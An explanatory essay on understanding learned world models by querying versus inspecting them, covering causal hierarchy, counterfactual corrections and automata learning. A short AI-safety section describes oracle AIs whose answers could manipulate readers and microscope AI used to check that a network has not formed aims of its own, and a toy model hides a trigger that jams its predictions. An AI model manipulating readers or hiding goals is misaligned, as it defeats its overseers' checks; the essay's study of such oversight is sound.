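# Understanding a Learned World Model by Querying It or by Inspecting It

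## What a learned world model is and what understanding one could mean

A world model is a learned system, usually a neural network, that predicts what follows from a situation and a sequence of actions. Given a picture of a cup on a table and the instruction to push the cup, it might produce a video of the cup falling to the floor. Robots and software agents use such predictions to compare plans before acting, and developers use them to train agents without wearing out real machines. The idea goes back to at least 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and test actions on these models before taking them, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory recounts in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

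WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi institute presented PAN 2, a world model it launched in November 2026, as a way for people and AI agents to ask "What happens if I do this?" Suppose someone can ask a model any question of this kind, as often as they like, but never looks at the numbers inside it. Whether they can come to understand the model this way depends on how it works and on what "understand" means.

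### The parts of a world model

Most world models have an encoder and a dynamics function, and some also have a decoder. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes them out for a model that handles an observation $x_t$ (a camera image, say) and an action $a_t$ at each time step $t$:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$
$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$
$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$
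$$\hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The first line is a running memory, which the model updates after every action. The second is the encoder, which uses the memory to compress the image into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. The third predicts $z_t$ without using the image, and together with the first it makes up the dynamics function. The last line is the decoder, which turns $z_t$ back into an image. The wavy sign means that the model draws a value from a probability distribution, so one situation can lead to several predicted futures. The memory and $z_t$ together form the latent state, the internal vector that summarises the situation and that the model uses to make predictions.

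To predict several steps ahead, the model encodes one real observation and receives no others. At each step, it takes an action as input, updates its memory, and predicts the next $\hat{z}$. It then uses that prediction, with the next action, as if it had been encoded from a real image. A chain of predictions like this, each the input to the next, is called a rollout. The decoder can produce an image at every step, but the rollout doesn't need it.

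The model has a memory because a single observation rarely contains everything that matters. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on world models for software agents, gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state of the computer while the screen shows nothing informative. The change may become visible only later, when some program looks for the file.

The network builds its latent state from its observations, and this state need not match the environment's true state one to one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against treating the latent state as a copy of the true state. The network may merge situations that differ or separate situations that are equivalent.

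Zhu also separates models that take the action as an input from models that only continue a video. A network trained on video without a record of the actions taken averages over what people tended to do in the footage. It can continue a scene, but it cannot predict how the outcome of pressing a button would differ from that of leaving it alone.

### What current systems produce

The newest systems differ most visibly in their outputs. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest interactive video model on 27 October 2026. A user moves through a generated scene in real time and changes it by typing, for instance to alter the weather or add a character. Google DeepMind acknowledges on the model's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, that objects and visual details can drift as a simulation runs, and that a session lasts a few minutes. Several of the company's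 Gemini models also help keep events coherent, so an answer from Genie 4 comes from a group of networks, and a wrong answer does not show which of them caused the error.

*PAN 2* (Xing, 2026) describes a system that explicitly splits the work between two models. A language model writes a structured description of the next state, and a diffusion model, which generates images by refining noise, renders the matching video. The system completed 75.1% of individual steps in multi-step plans but only 34.0% of whole plans. Four independent steps at that rate would all succeed about 32% of the time, so the gap is roughly what one would expect when errors accumulate along a rollout. Removing either model reduced the share of completed plans to zero.

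World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates images, video and explicit 3D scenes. In one of its main uses, the "action" is a camera movement, which is much less than most people would expect of a model of the world.

Other models give their predictions as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to work through array sizes and memory allocation to predict the resulting out-of-memory error. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) uses the term "text world model" broadly, for anything that takes a state and an action and returns a description of the next state. This can be a general language model with a suitable prompt, a purpose-trained predictor or an executable program. Text is attractive because people can read, edit and check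 it.

A fourth group, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), learns to predict the next latent state rather than images or text. Zhu explains that an encoder could meet this goal trivially by outputting the same constant for every observation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) prevents this by constraining the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. LeWAM plans by trying out sampled actions on its latent dynamics, and it raised success on long-horizon visual planning tasks to 46.2%, from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs. Someone who queries a model of this kind gets back an action or a string of numbers. To find out what the numbers represent, they would need further tools, such as a probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a named quantity from a model's activations.

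The Shanghai team objects to classifying world models by their output, as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li does in a well-known scheme that divides them into renderers, simulators and planners. The team argues that one internal model could produce pixels, state vectors or proposed actions, depending on how one queries it. If so, the form of an output is poor evidence about the internal model that produced it.

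### A narrower meaning of the term

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, often use "world model" in a less demanding sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network represent the current state of the world, not that it predict the effects of actions. Roughly, a network contains a world model in this sense if a simple function, typically a linear one, can compute a simplified description of the world from the network's activations. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same description from the raw input.

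Li and colleagues deliberately leave the network's performance out of their definition. A lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from the sequence of moves, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. They add that some of the best-known systems presented as world models would not necessarily contain one by their definition. Under this narrower usage, even a perfect record of correct answers doesn't show whether a system has a world model. The wider usage suits the study of querying better, because a question about an action requires a model that responds to actions.

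### Queries, inspection and a lamp

Querying a model means giving it an input and reading the output without looking at its internals. Inspecting a model means reading or changing its weights, the numbers set by training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Changing an activation and then reading the output also counts as inspection.

The owner of a model often decides whether outsiders can inspect it or only query it. The PAN 2 release includes the video model's weights and the code, so outsiders can do both. Google DeepMind opened Genie 4 to trusted testers first and announced that access through an app and a programming interface would come later. People who use a model that way can only query it.

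A toy example illustrates the difference. A lamp has one button, and at each step a person either presses it or waits. The lamp is lit when the number of presses so far is a multiple of three, including zero, so it starts lit. Three networks have learned to predict whether the lamp is lit.

Model A counts presses modulo 3. Its latent state is 0, 1 or 2. A press adds 1 to the state, except that 2 returns to 0, and a wait leaves it unchanged. The model predicts "lit" in state 0. Model B counts presses modulo 6 and predicts "lit" in states 0 and 3.

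| Action | Presses so far | State of Model A | State of Model B | Predicted lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | lit |
| press | 1 | 1 | 1 | dark |
| wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | dark |
| press | 2 | 2 | 2 | dark |
| press | 3 | 0 | 3 | lit |
| press | 4 | 1 | 4 | dark |
| press | 5 | 2 | 5 | dark |
| press | 6 | 0 | 0 | lit |

The last column is the same for both models, however long the sequence runs. Both are accurate, meaning their answers match the real lamp.

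Model C behaves like Model A with one exception. If the first 20 actions match one particular sequence of presses and waits, out of 1,048,576 possible sequences, C predicts that the lamp will stay lit permanently. C therefore has to track both the count and whether the actions so far match that sequence. The real lamp does not behave this way, so C is inaccurate, but only after that sequence.

A model's interface is the full table that maps action sequences to distributions over observations, and it is all that queries can reveal. Models A and B have the same interface, so they are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same answer to every query. C's interface differs from theirs only in entries that begin with the special sequence.

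### Three senses of understanding

In the weakest sense, a person understands a model if they can predict its answers. Anyone who knows the multiple-of-three rule can predict the answers of A and B, and those of C until the special opening turns up. Prediction need not involve much insight, since someone with a big enough table of past answers could do it just as well by looking them up, as the tic-tac-toe program does.

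Knowing what environment the model encodes also requires knowing which situations it distinguishes, how each action leads from one to another, and what an observer would see in each. Models A and B encode a lamp with a cycle of three, while Model C encodes a lamp with the same cycle and a hidden catch that can jam it on. An account of C that left out the catch would describe the real lamp correctly but the model incorrectly. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model it explains, whether or not the model matches the world, so the account that includes the catch is faithful.

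The third sense is knowing the mechanism, the internal steps by which the model computes its answers. A and B differ here. Model B's state also shows whether the number of presses is odd or even, since states 1, 3 and 5 occur only after an odd number. Model A's state doesn't show this, because it is 0 after both three and six presses. B's state therefore contains a fact about the world that A's lacks, but that fact never affects B's answers. On the narrower definition of a world model, which looks at what the activations represent, this could count as a difference in what the two have learned about the lamp, though it doesn't matter for predicting when the lamp will be lit.

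Mechanism also matters for predicting whether good performance will carry over to situations outside the test, which Li and colleagues observe is often the issue in disputes over world models. This can depend heavily on whether a network is counting presses or has memorised the sequences it saw.

### Who has favoured questions, and who inspection

In AI safety, the choice between querying a model and inspecting it goes back to worries about very capable systems that act on their own. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Confining a system to answers limits what it can do but leaves it useful. They did not think this made it safe, because an answer can manipulate the person who reads it. Armstrong later proposed a design in which the training score counts only answers that nobody reads,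 which removes the incentive to influence the reader.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system called "Scientist AI". One part is a world model that generates theories to explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the answers are. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. Users would learn about the world by asking it questions, and could also have it estimate whether an action proposed by another AI is likely to cause harm.

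Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, favoured inspecting the model, an idea Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In "microscope AI", developers train a network to predict some body of data and then study its internals to find out what it has learned. People act on that knowledge themselves, and the network never acts. Hubinger would use the same tools to check that the network had not come to pursue aims of its own, so the check would not depend on trusting its answers. The proposal depends heavily on tools that can read a large network well enough to extract new knowledge, and on that knowledge taking a form people can follow. Three states of a lamp are easy to recognise once found, but a network trained on chemistry or the weather may have learned quantities that nobody has named.

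## The questions that can be put to a world model

Some questions require much more of a world model than others. The least demanding is what will probably happen next. The most demanding is what would have happened in a particular past event if someone had acted differently, and a model can make perfect predictions without containing the answer. For a boat steered through a current that nobody can see, the first question is where the boat will probably go next, and the second is where it would have ended up on a particular past trip if the pilot had steered differently.

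| Query | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The boat's course so far | Where it will probably be next |
| Rollout | A starting position and a series of rudder commands | Where those commands would take it, given the currents it might meet |
| Edited scene | A picture with something changed, such as the boat's position | The next picture, to compare with the prediction for the unedited one |
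| Backward question | A position and the command that led there | Where the boat could have been before |
| Counterfactual | The command it received, where it ended up, and a different command | Where it would have ended up in the same current |

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sorts questions about cause and effect into seeing, doing and imagining, the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Seeing covers what a symptom indicates about a disease, doing covers whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers what would have happened if the patient had acted differently. Predictions belong to seeing, rollouts and most edited scenes to doing, and counterfactuals to imagining. Backward questions, which go from effect to cause, have no fixed level.

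### Predictions and rollouts

For a plain prediction, the model receives the observations so far and returns a distribution over the next one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this framing as common to today's dominant world models. The prediction is evidence of regularities in the training data, including the habits of whoever was acting. If the people in the footage pressed the lamp's button only when the lamp was off, the model will predict that a lit lamp stays lit, but this doesn't show what pressing the button would do to a lit lamp.

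In a rollout, the person asking chooses the actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a reward in each step, the score that an agent learns to maximise, so the answer can include an action's reward as well as its consequences. Causal researchers write $P(y \mid x)$ for the chance of $y$ after seeing $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the chance of $y$ after someone makes $x$ happen. A person who asks for a rollout wants the second, but a model trained on recorded data may have learned only the first.

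*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the two coincide. The recorded actions must have depended only on things the model also observes, plus independent randomness, and the data must cover the actions people later ask about. The first condition fails if a skipper feels a current that the model doesn't observe and steers against it. When the current pushes right, the skipper steers left and the boat goes straight. A model trained on these records will predict that steering left keeps a boat on a straight course, and more records from the same skipper would only make it more confident. The second condition fails if the records come from an autopilot that never turned hard and people ask about hard turns. Models can be badly wrong about actions they have rarely seen.

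A rollout is therefore good evidence of what the model predicts, because it reads an entry of the model's interface directly. It is evidence about real boats only if the training data met these conditions. The model trained on the skipper's records would produce rollouts as smoothly as any other model, so a smooth rollout doesn't show that the conditions were met.

### Edited scenes

A person can also ask about events that no available action could cause by changing the starting scene, running the model again and comparing the two predictions. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, trained a video predictor specifically to answer such questions. During training, the network sees one whole frame of a video and only about 1% of the small square patches that make up the next frame. To fill in the rest, it must infer from those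 patches how things moved and apply that motion to the first frame. The few visible patches therefore control the motion in the prediction.

A person can take a photograph of a cup, copy one patch of the cup into an otherwise blank second frame, slightly to the right of its original position, and have the trained network fill in the rest. If the network treats the cup as one object, the whole cup moves to the right. Copying a patch to its original position keeps that part of the scene still. The pixels that move together trace the outline of an object, although the training videos had no object labels.

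A similar edit measures motion between two real frames. The person adds a faint mark to one pixel of the first frame and looks for where it appears in the predicted second frame. If $\Psi(p)$ is the prediction for the original input and $\Psi(\bar{p})$ is the prediction for the marked one, the mark has moved to wherever $|\Psi(\bar{p}) - \Psi(p)|$ is largest. A mark that is too faint may get lost, while a strong one can make the input unlike anything in the training data. Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, avoid both problems by using the derivative of the output with respect to the pixel. Software computes this derivative by working back through the network's weights, so this version goes beyond querying.

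Venkatesh and colleagues tested the approach on Physion v1.5, a benchmark of simulated scenes in which objects roll, fall and collide. The system has to predict whether two objects will touch and, in a separate task, detect whether they already have. The network had learned from ordinary videos of people, and only a simple classifier on top of it learned from Physion. The network scored 75.9% on prediction and 89.1% on detection, against 73.4% and 87.0% for V-JEPA, a leading video model at the time. A model trained on the exact 3D positions of particles in Physion's own scenes scored 76.4% and 98.8%.

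These scores are weaker evidence for querying than they look, because the classifier also received the network's internal features, which are activations. With the features alone, it scored 73.6% and 89.1%. The motion, object outlines and other structures found through edits added 2.3 points on prediction and nothing on detection. The outlines are better evidence. An object detector for everyday photographs trained on them had an average precision of 8.2, close to the 8.4 of CutLER, a method designed to find objects without labels.

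The same edits failed on VideoMAE, a similar network trained with patches hidden at random positions. Its predictions were blurred and showed no coherent movement, so the researchers could not extract any outlines. These results don't show whether VideoMAE failed to learn about objects or learned about them in a way that these edits could not bring out.

Bear and colleagues call any systematically modified input a counterfactual. Pearl's meaning is narrower and concerns a particular event that has already happened. Their motion measurement comes close to Pearl's meaning, though, because the visible patches of the second frame carry information about how things moved.

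### Backward questions

Answering a backward question means working out what the state was before an action, given the result. If a press has just lit the three-press lamp, the number of presses beforehand was one short of a multiple of three. If a press has left it dark, the lamp may have been lit or dark before, so a backward question can have several correct answers. Someone with only a forward model could try every starting state and keep those that lead to the right result. This is easy with three states but infeasible with images, because there are far too many possible images to try.

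In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) wanted to help people without technical training see why an agent had not done what they expected. They added a second network, a "reverse world model", to DreamerV3, a system that learns to act by practising inside its own world model. They trained the reverse model on the same records in reverse order to estimate $P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the chance of each earlier state given the later state and the action. The person names the action they wanted, and the reverse model generates a picture of the scene in which the agent would have taken it.

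An action can lead to the right result from a scene in which the agent wouldn't choose it. The method connects results to the agent's choices by using records of the agent's own runs, each of which pairs an action with a scene in which the agent took it.

The researchers tested these pictures on 70 people recruited online, randomly assigning 37 to a group with explanations and 33 to a group without. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world where the recipe might call for lava or milk from a cow. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the world, and participants had to identify the change. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work. Beside each snapshot, the explanation group also saw the scene the agent would have needed to act correctly. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a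 random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All these differences were statistically significant. The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time per scenario (3.55 minutes against 3.68).

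The task was unusually favourable to this kind of explanation. The researchers overfitted each agent to one layout so that it would fail when they changed something. The scene the agent "expected" was therefore close to the original layout, and participants could find the change by comparing two pictures. A plain image of the original layout might have helped just as much, but no group received one. Participants also never had to control the agent using what they had learned.

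The backward answer comes from a different network, so it is evidence about the forward model only to the extent that both networks learned the same things from the shared records.

### Counterfactuals and Pearl's three steps

Suppose a boat turned left and hit a rock. Whether it would have missed the rock by turning right is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on the current that this boat met. A rollout of a right turn shows where boats that turn right end up in the currents they might meet. Researchers, including Singh and colleagues, often call any rollout of an action that nobody took "counterfactual", which makes the difference easy to miss.

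Pearl's method for answering such a question needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each quantity from its causes and from hidden background factors. For the boat, a single equation is enough:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the boat's position, $a_t$ the action and $\varepsilon_t$ the current. The method has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the hidden circumstances, so the boat's final position shows something about the current. Action replaces the left turn with a right turn and leaves everything else alone. Prediction runs the equation again with the inferred current.

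Abduction separates a counterfactual from a rollout, and it requires knowing what stays the same when the action changes. The LessWrong introduction *What is a counterfactual* explains this with a game played with a die. To say how play would have gone after a different move, one has to know how the game uses chance, in particular whether the player would have got the same roll.

An experiment doesn't show how patients who received a drug would have fared without it. As Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), researchers cannot run the experiment again on the same people without the drug. If 60% of patients in a trial recover with the drug and 60% recover without it, the drug may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have cured some patients and kept an equal number from recovering.

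Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Answers at a higher level fix the answers at lower levels, but for almost all causal models the reverse does not hold. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains this with pairs of models. For any model that answers questions about seeing, there is always another that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about doing. In general, there are also pairs of models that give the same answers about every action but different answers about counterfactuals. There are exceptions, but Ibeling and Icard (2021) showed in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the models whose higher-level answers can be worked out without substantive assumptions form a "meager" set, which is negligibly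 small in a mathematical sense.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that language models are among the exceptions, because their structure gives the probabilities at all three levels the same form. The result holds when one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the model causes. It does not cover the boat example, where the question also includes what actually happened.

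### Counterfactuals from a JEPA world model

*Counterfactual World Models* applies the theorem to learned world models, mainly JEPAs, which predict the next latent state. It proves that training on factual transitions (records of what was done and what followed) cannot determine the answers to counterfactual questions, however much data there is or however large the network. Each record shows the outcome of one action, but not what another action would have done under the same hidden conditions.

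The proof starts from an example. Let $U$ be a hidden number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome of action $a$ is $U$. In one world, the outcome of action $a'$ is also $U$, while in another it is $1-U$. Both actions produce outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds, so no record of actions and outcomes can distinguish the worlds. But if someone takes action $a$ and gets 0.2, they would have got 0.2 with $a'$ in the first world and 0.8 in the second.

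The paper shows that using a generative model does not solve the problem either. Such a model turns random noise into an outcome, so a person could infer which noise value would produce the observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But the network can pair noise values with outcomes differently for each action, as $U$ and $1-U$ do, without changing any of its predicted distributions. Training never compares the pairings for different actions, so nothing makes the reused noise represent the same physical conditions.

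Getting an answer takes an assumption about how the world works. The paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do. It then corrects the model's prediction with the outcome that was observed:

$$\hat{y}' = y + (m' - m).$$

Here $y$ is what happened, $m$ is the model's prediction for the action taken, $m'$ is its prediction for the alternative, and $\hat{y}'$ is the corrected answer. The method needs two ordinary queries and no retraining.

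Suppose the model predicts that action +2 will move the boat 2.0 metres, but it moves only 1.4. The model predicts 3.0 metres for action +3. The corrected answer is

$$1.4 + (3.0 - 2.0) = 2.4.$$

The current caused the shortfall of 0.6 metres, and the correction applies the same shortfall to the other action. Without the correction, the model would predict 3.0 metres, which doesn't account for the current's observed effect.

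The figure of 2.4 depends on the shortfall having come from a push. A worn motor that delivered 70% of each command would also have moved the boat 1.4 metres, but with action +3 it would have moved it 2.1. If the motor was worn, the correction can make an answer worse. For action −2, the model predicts −2.0 and the corrected answer is −2.6, but the boat would have moved −1.4, so the uncorrected prediction is closer.

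Even with separate forces, the correction is only approximate. A different command takes the boat to a different place, where the current may push differently, and this takes time to matter. For a transition that lasts a time $h$, the paper writes the outcome as

$$F_h = z + h\,v(z,a) + h\,w(z,\varepsilon) + R_h,$$

with the starting state $z$, one term for the action, one for the disturbance, and a remainder $R_h$ of typical size at most $Ch^2$, where $C$ is a constant. The disturbance term is the same for both actions and cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. This leaves a typical error of at most $2Ch^2$. The disturbance itself spreads outcomes by an amount proportional to $h$, so the squared error is a fraction of order $h^2$ of the variance it causes. This is the paper's $O(h^2)$ bound. For short enough transitions, halving the duration cuts that fraction to about a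 quarter. The paper also proves that no method using the same information can improve on this rate in every such system. How short is short enough varies from one system to another, and factual records cannot settle it.

The paper tested the method on rendered simulations, which can replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. On four simulators, including a robot hand and a task of carrying liquid, the correction raised $R^2$ from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor given the simulator's exact rules and starting state, but not the outcome, reached about 50%. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the corrected model reached 90–94% after training on sixteen times more data. For these scores, a trained readout first converted latent states into physical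 quantities such as joint angles, much as a probe does. Applying the correction directly to the latent states gave 73–94% on the first four simulators.

The corrected model also helped with planning in hindsight. In 35–69% of cases, it found a command that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome succeeded in 14–23% of cases.

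The failures came where the theory predicted them:

- When the disturbance scaled the command, as a worn motor does, $R^2$ on the robot hand fell to about −12% after the readout, against 41–42% without the correction. A negative score is worse than always guessing the average.
- When a robot might or might not touch a block, the correction made predictions of the block's velocity worse, even with exact averages from the simulator.
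- Some measurements hide the direction of the disturbance. The cosine of an underwater vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points up or down by a given angle, and the correction fails on it. It works on the sine.
- Raw pixels also fail. Adding the difference between two predicted images to a real one leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat, instead of moving the boat.

All of these tests took place in simulation, and each correction covered a single transition. Someone with a real robot would need other evidence that the disturbance acts as a separate force. Records cannot confirm this assumption, though they can sometimes show that it is false, for instance when larger commands produce more widely scattered outcomes.

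### What unrestricted questioning can mean

Unrestricted questioning can mean letting a person give the model any input, as often as they like. With enough queries, they could in principle learn any entry in the interface, including the predicted outcomes of actions nobody has taken. Even then, some questions may have no answer in the model.

Nothing about the three-press lamp is random, so a new rollout with a wait at step 4 answers the counterfactual question "Would the lamp have been lit if I had waited at step 4?" The same is true of any deterministic model if one can restart it from the same state and repeat the other actions. Answering a counterfactual question takes more than a rollout only when something hidden could have turned out differently.

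Even when a world model could answer what would have happened under a different action, querying it through its interface may not determine the answer. The interface gives the distribution of outcomes for each action, but not which outcome of one action goes with which outcome of another. Two models could agree on every distribution while one behaves like the world with $U$ and the other like the world with $1-U$. No number of queries about what follows an action would distinguish them.

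Someone who controls the model's random seed, the number that determines its random draws, could run two actions with the same seed and get one definite outcome for each. This is a small step towards inspection, because it fixes a value that is normally random. The pair of outcomes shows how this particular network turns noise into predictions, and another network trained equally well on the same data could pair outcomes differently.

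The gap is harder to notice in models that work in text, because they accept a counterfactual question in ordinary words and return a fluent reply. One can at least check whether the reply takes into account what actually happened. The answer for action +3 should be different if the boat moved 1.8 metres than if it moved 1.4. If the model replies "3.0" in both cases, it is giving the answer for an average boat. A reply of "2.8" after the boat moved 1.8 metres does use the outcome, but it is justified only if the current pushes the boat by the same amount whatever the command, and training on factual transitions could not have shown whether that is true.

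## Recovering hidden states from answers alone

Queries show which situations a model's latent state must distinguish, though they never show the state itself. The three-press lamp is dark after one press of its button and after two, but another press leaves it dark in the first case and lights it in the second. Any model that predicts both results must be in different states after one press and after two, even though it answers "dark" both times.

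Researchers have turned this reasoning into a procedure that uses only a model's answers to map all of its states and how actions connect them. The procedure works for models with a finite number of states. It also needs a way to tell when the map is wrong, which is the hard part when the model is a neural network.

### Histories that no experiment can separate

Edward F. Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) studies machines that an experimenter can examine only by choosing inputs and observing outputs. A sequential machine has a finite number of states. At each step it receives an input, moves to a new state and shows an output that depends on that state. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both.

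Merging indistinguishable states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) traces methods for this to David Huffman in 1954 and to Moore. One way is to group the states by output, then split any group whose members move to different groups under the same action, and repeat until nothing splits. For Model B, which counts presses modulo 6, the first groups are the lit states {0, 3} and the dark states {1, 2, 4, 5}. A press lights the lamp from states 2 and 5 but not from 1 and 4, so the dark group splits into {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Nothing splits after that, and the three groups correspond to the three states of Model A.

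Moore also proved that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, some different machine would have given the same results. One example is a copy of the original with an added counter that changes the output after more steps than the longest experiment took. An experimenter therefore cannot identify a machine from a finite set of experiments without knowing something about it in advance, such as a limit on how many states it has.

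He also showed that in some machines every pair of states is distinguishable, yet no single experiment reveals which state the machine started in, because the inputs that separate one pair destroy the evidence about another. This matters less for world models, because someone who can restart a model from the same point can run a new experiment each time. Ron Rivest and Robert Schapire later found learning methods for machines that can't be reset, a situation closer to that of someone testing a physical robot.

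Merging states requires a list of them, which a person outside the model doesn't have. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the late 1950s starts from histories instead. Let $O(u)$ be the model's answer after the action sequence $u$, and let $uw$ be $u$ followed by $w$. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation separates them:

$$u \sim v \quad\text{if and only if}\quad O(uw) = O(vw)\ \text{for every } w.$$

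The continuation $w$ may be empty, so equivalent histories also have the same answer now. This definition treats a state as a set of histories that are all equivalent to one another, and it uses only the interface.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no answers, such as whether the lamp is lit. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the standard form, in which a finite machine can reproduce the answers exactly if and only if the histories fall into finitely many of these sets, and the smallest such machine has one state for each set. If a machine had fewer states than there are sets, two histories from different sets would lead to the same state. The machine would then answer every continuation identically for both histories, although some continuation separates them. Conversely, the sets themselves can serve as states. If no continuation separates $u$ from $v$, none separates them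 after the same action is added to both, so each action leads from a set to exactly one next set.

The lamp has three sets of histories, one for each remainder (0, 1 or 2) when the number of presses is divided by 3. A second lamp might be lit whenever the numbers of presses and waits are equal. After five presses it needs five waits to light, and after six it needs six, so every number of presses is a separate state. No finite machine can describe this second lamp exactly, although one with enough states could match it for any given number of steps.

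### Angluin's algorithm

Using the definition directly would require trying infinitely many continuations. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) showed that a learner can manage with a few well-chosen ones if it can ask two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the answer after a particular sequence of actions, which for a world model means a rollout from a fixed starting point. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and learns either that the machine is right or that it fails on a particular sequence, called a counterexample. Anything that can answer both kinds of query is a "minimally adequate teacher", a term still standard in work such as *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026).

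Angluin's L\* algorithm stores the answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each cell holds the answer after that history followed by that continuation. The upper rows are histories the learner has picked as candidate states. The lower rows extend each upper row by one action to show where the action leads.

The learner then repeats these steps:

1. **Fill the table** with membership queries.
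2. **Check that it is closed**, meaning that every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. If one doesn't, an action has led to a state that the table lacks, and the learner moves that row to the upper part.
3. **Check that it is consistent**, meaning that any two upper rows with the same entries still have the same entries after the same action. If they don't, the learner has treated two states as one. It adds a column that begins with that action and exposes the difference.
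4. **Propose a machine** once the table passes both checks. Each distinct upper row is a state, the lower rows supply the transitions, and the column for the empty continuation supplies the outputs.
5. **Make an equivalence query.** If it produces a counterexample, the learner adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the upper rows and returns to filling the table.

The lamp's only action is "press". The learner starts with one upper row, the empty history, and one column, "now". The lamp is lit for the empty history and dark after "press", the only lower row. Since "press" doesn't match the upper row, the learner moves it up and adds two presses as a new lower row. The lamp is also dark after two presses, so the new row matches "press".

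| History | Lamp now | Part of the table |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | lit | upper |
| 1 press | dark | upper |
| 2 presses | dark | lower |

This table is closed, and it is consistent because no two upper rows match. The proposed machine has two states. It starts lit, goes dark at the first press and stays dark after every later press, which fits all three answers.

The equivalence query returns "press, press, press", after which the real answer is "lit". The learner adds the histories of one, two and three presses to the upper rows. The table is now inconsistent, because one press and two presses both give "dark", but another press gives "dark" after one press and "lit" after two. The learner adds the column "after one more press".

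| History | Lamp now | After one more press | Part of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | lit | dark | upper |
| 1 press | dark | dark | upper |
| 2 presses | dark | lit | upper |
| 3 presses | lit | dark | upper |
| 4 presses | dark | dark | lower |

Three different rows remain: (lit, dark), (dark, dark) and (dark, lit). Three presses give the same row as none, so the machine is a cycle of three states, which the next equivalence query confirms. The learner needed two equivalence queries and the answers for zero to five presses. Including "wait" as an action adds rows but no states, because waiting never changes a row. Models A and B both produce this machine, whatever they do internally.

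The number of membership queries grows slowly with the size of the machine. Let $m$ be the number of states in the smallest correct machine, $k$ the number of actions and $\ell$ the length of the longest counterexample. An improved version of L\* that searches each counterexample more efficiently, an idea due to Rivest and Schapire, needs at most about

$$m^2(1+k) + m\log_2 \ell$$

membership queries, and at most $m$ equivalence queries.

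The smallest machine for Model C, whose lamp jams on after a particular opening of 20 actions, has 24 states. Three are the ordinary cycle, one is the jammed lamp, and 20 record how many actions of the opening have gone by, from 0 to 19. With two actions and counterexamples of about 20 steps, the formula gives roughly 1,800 membership queries, far fewer than the more than a million possible openings. So few are enough only because the teacher's counterexamples show the learner where to look.

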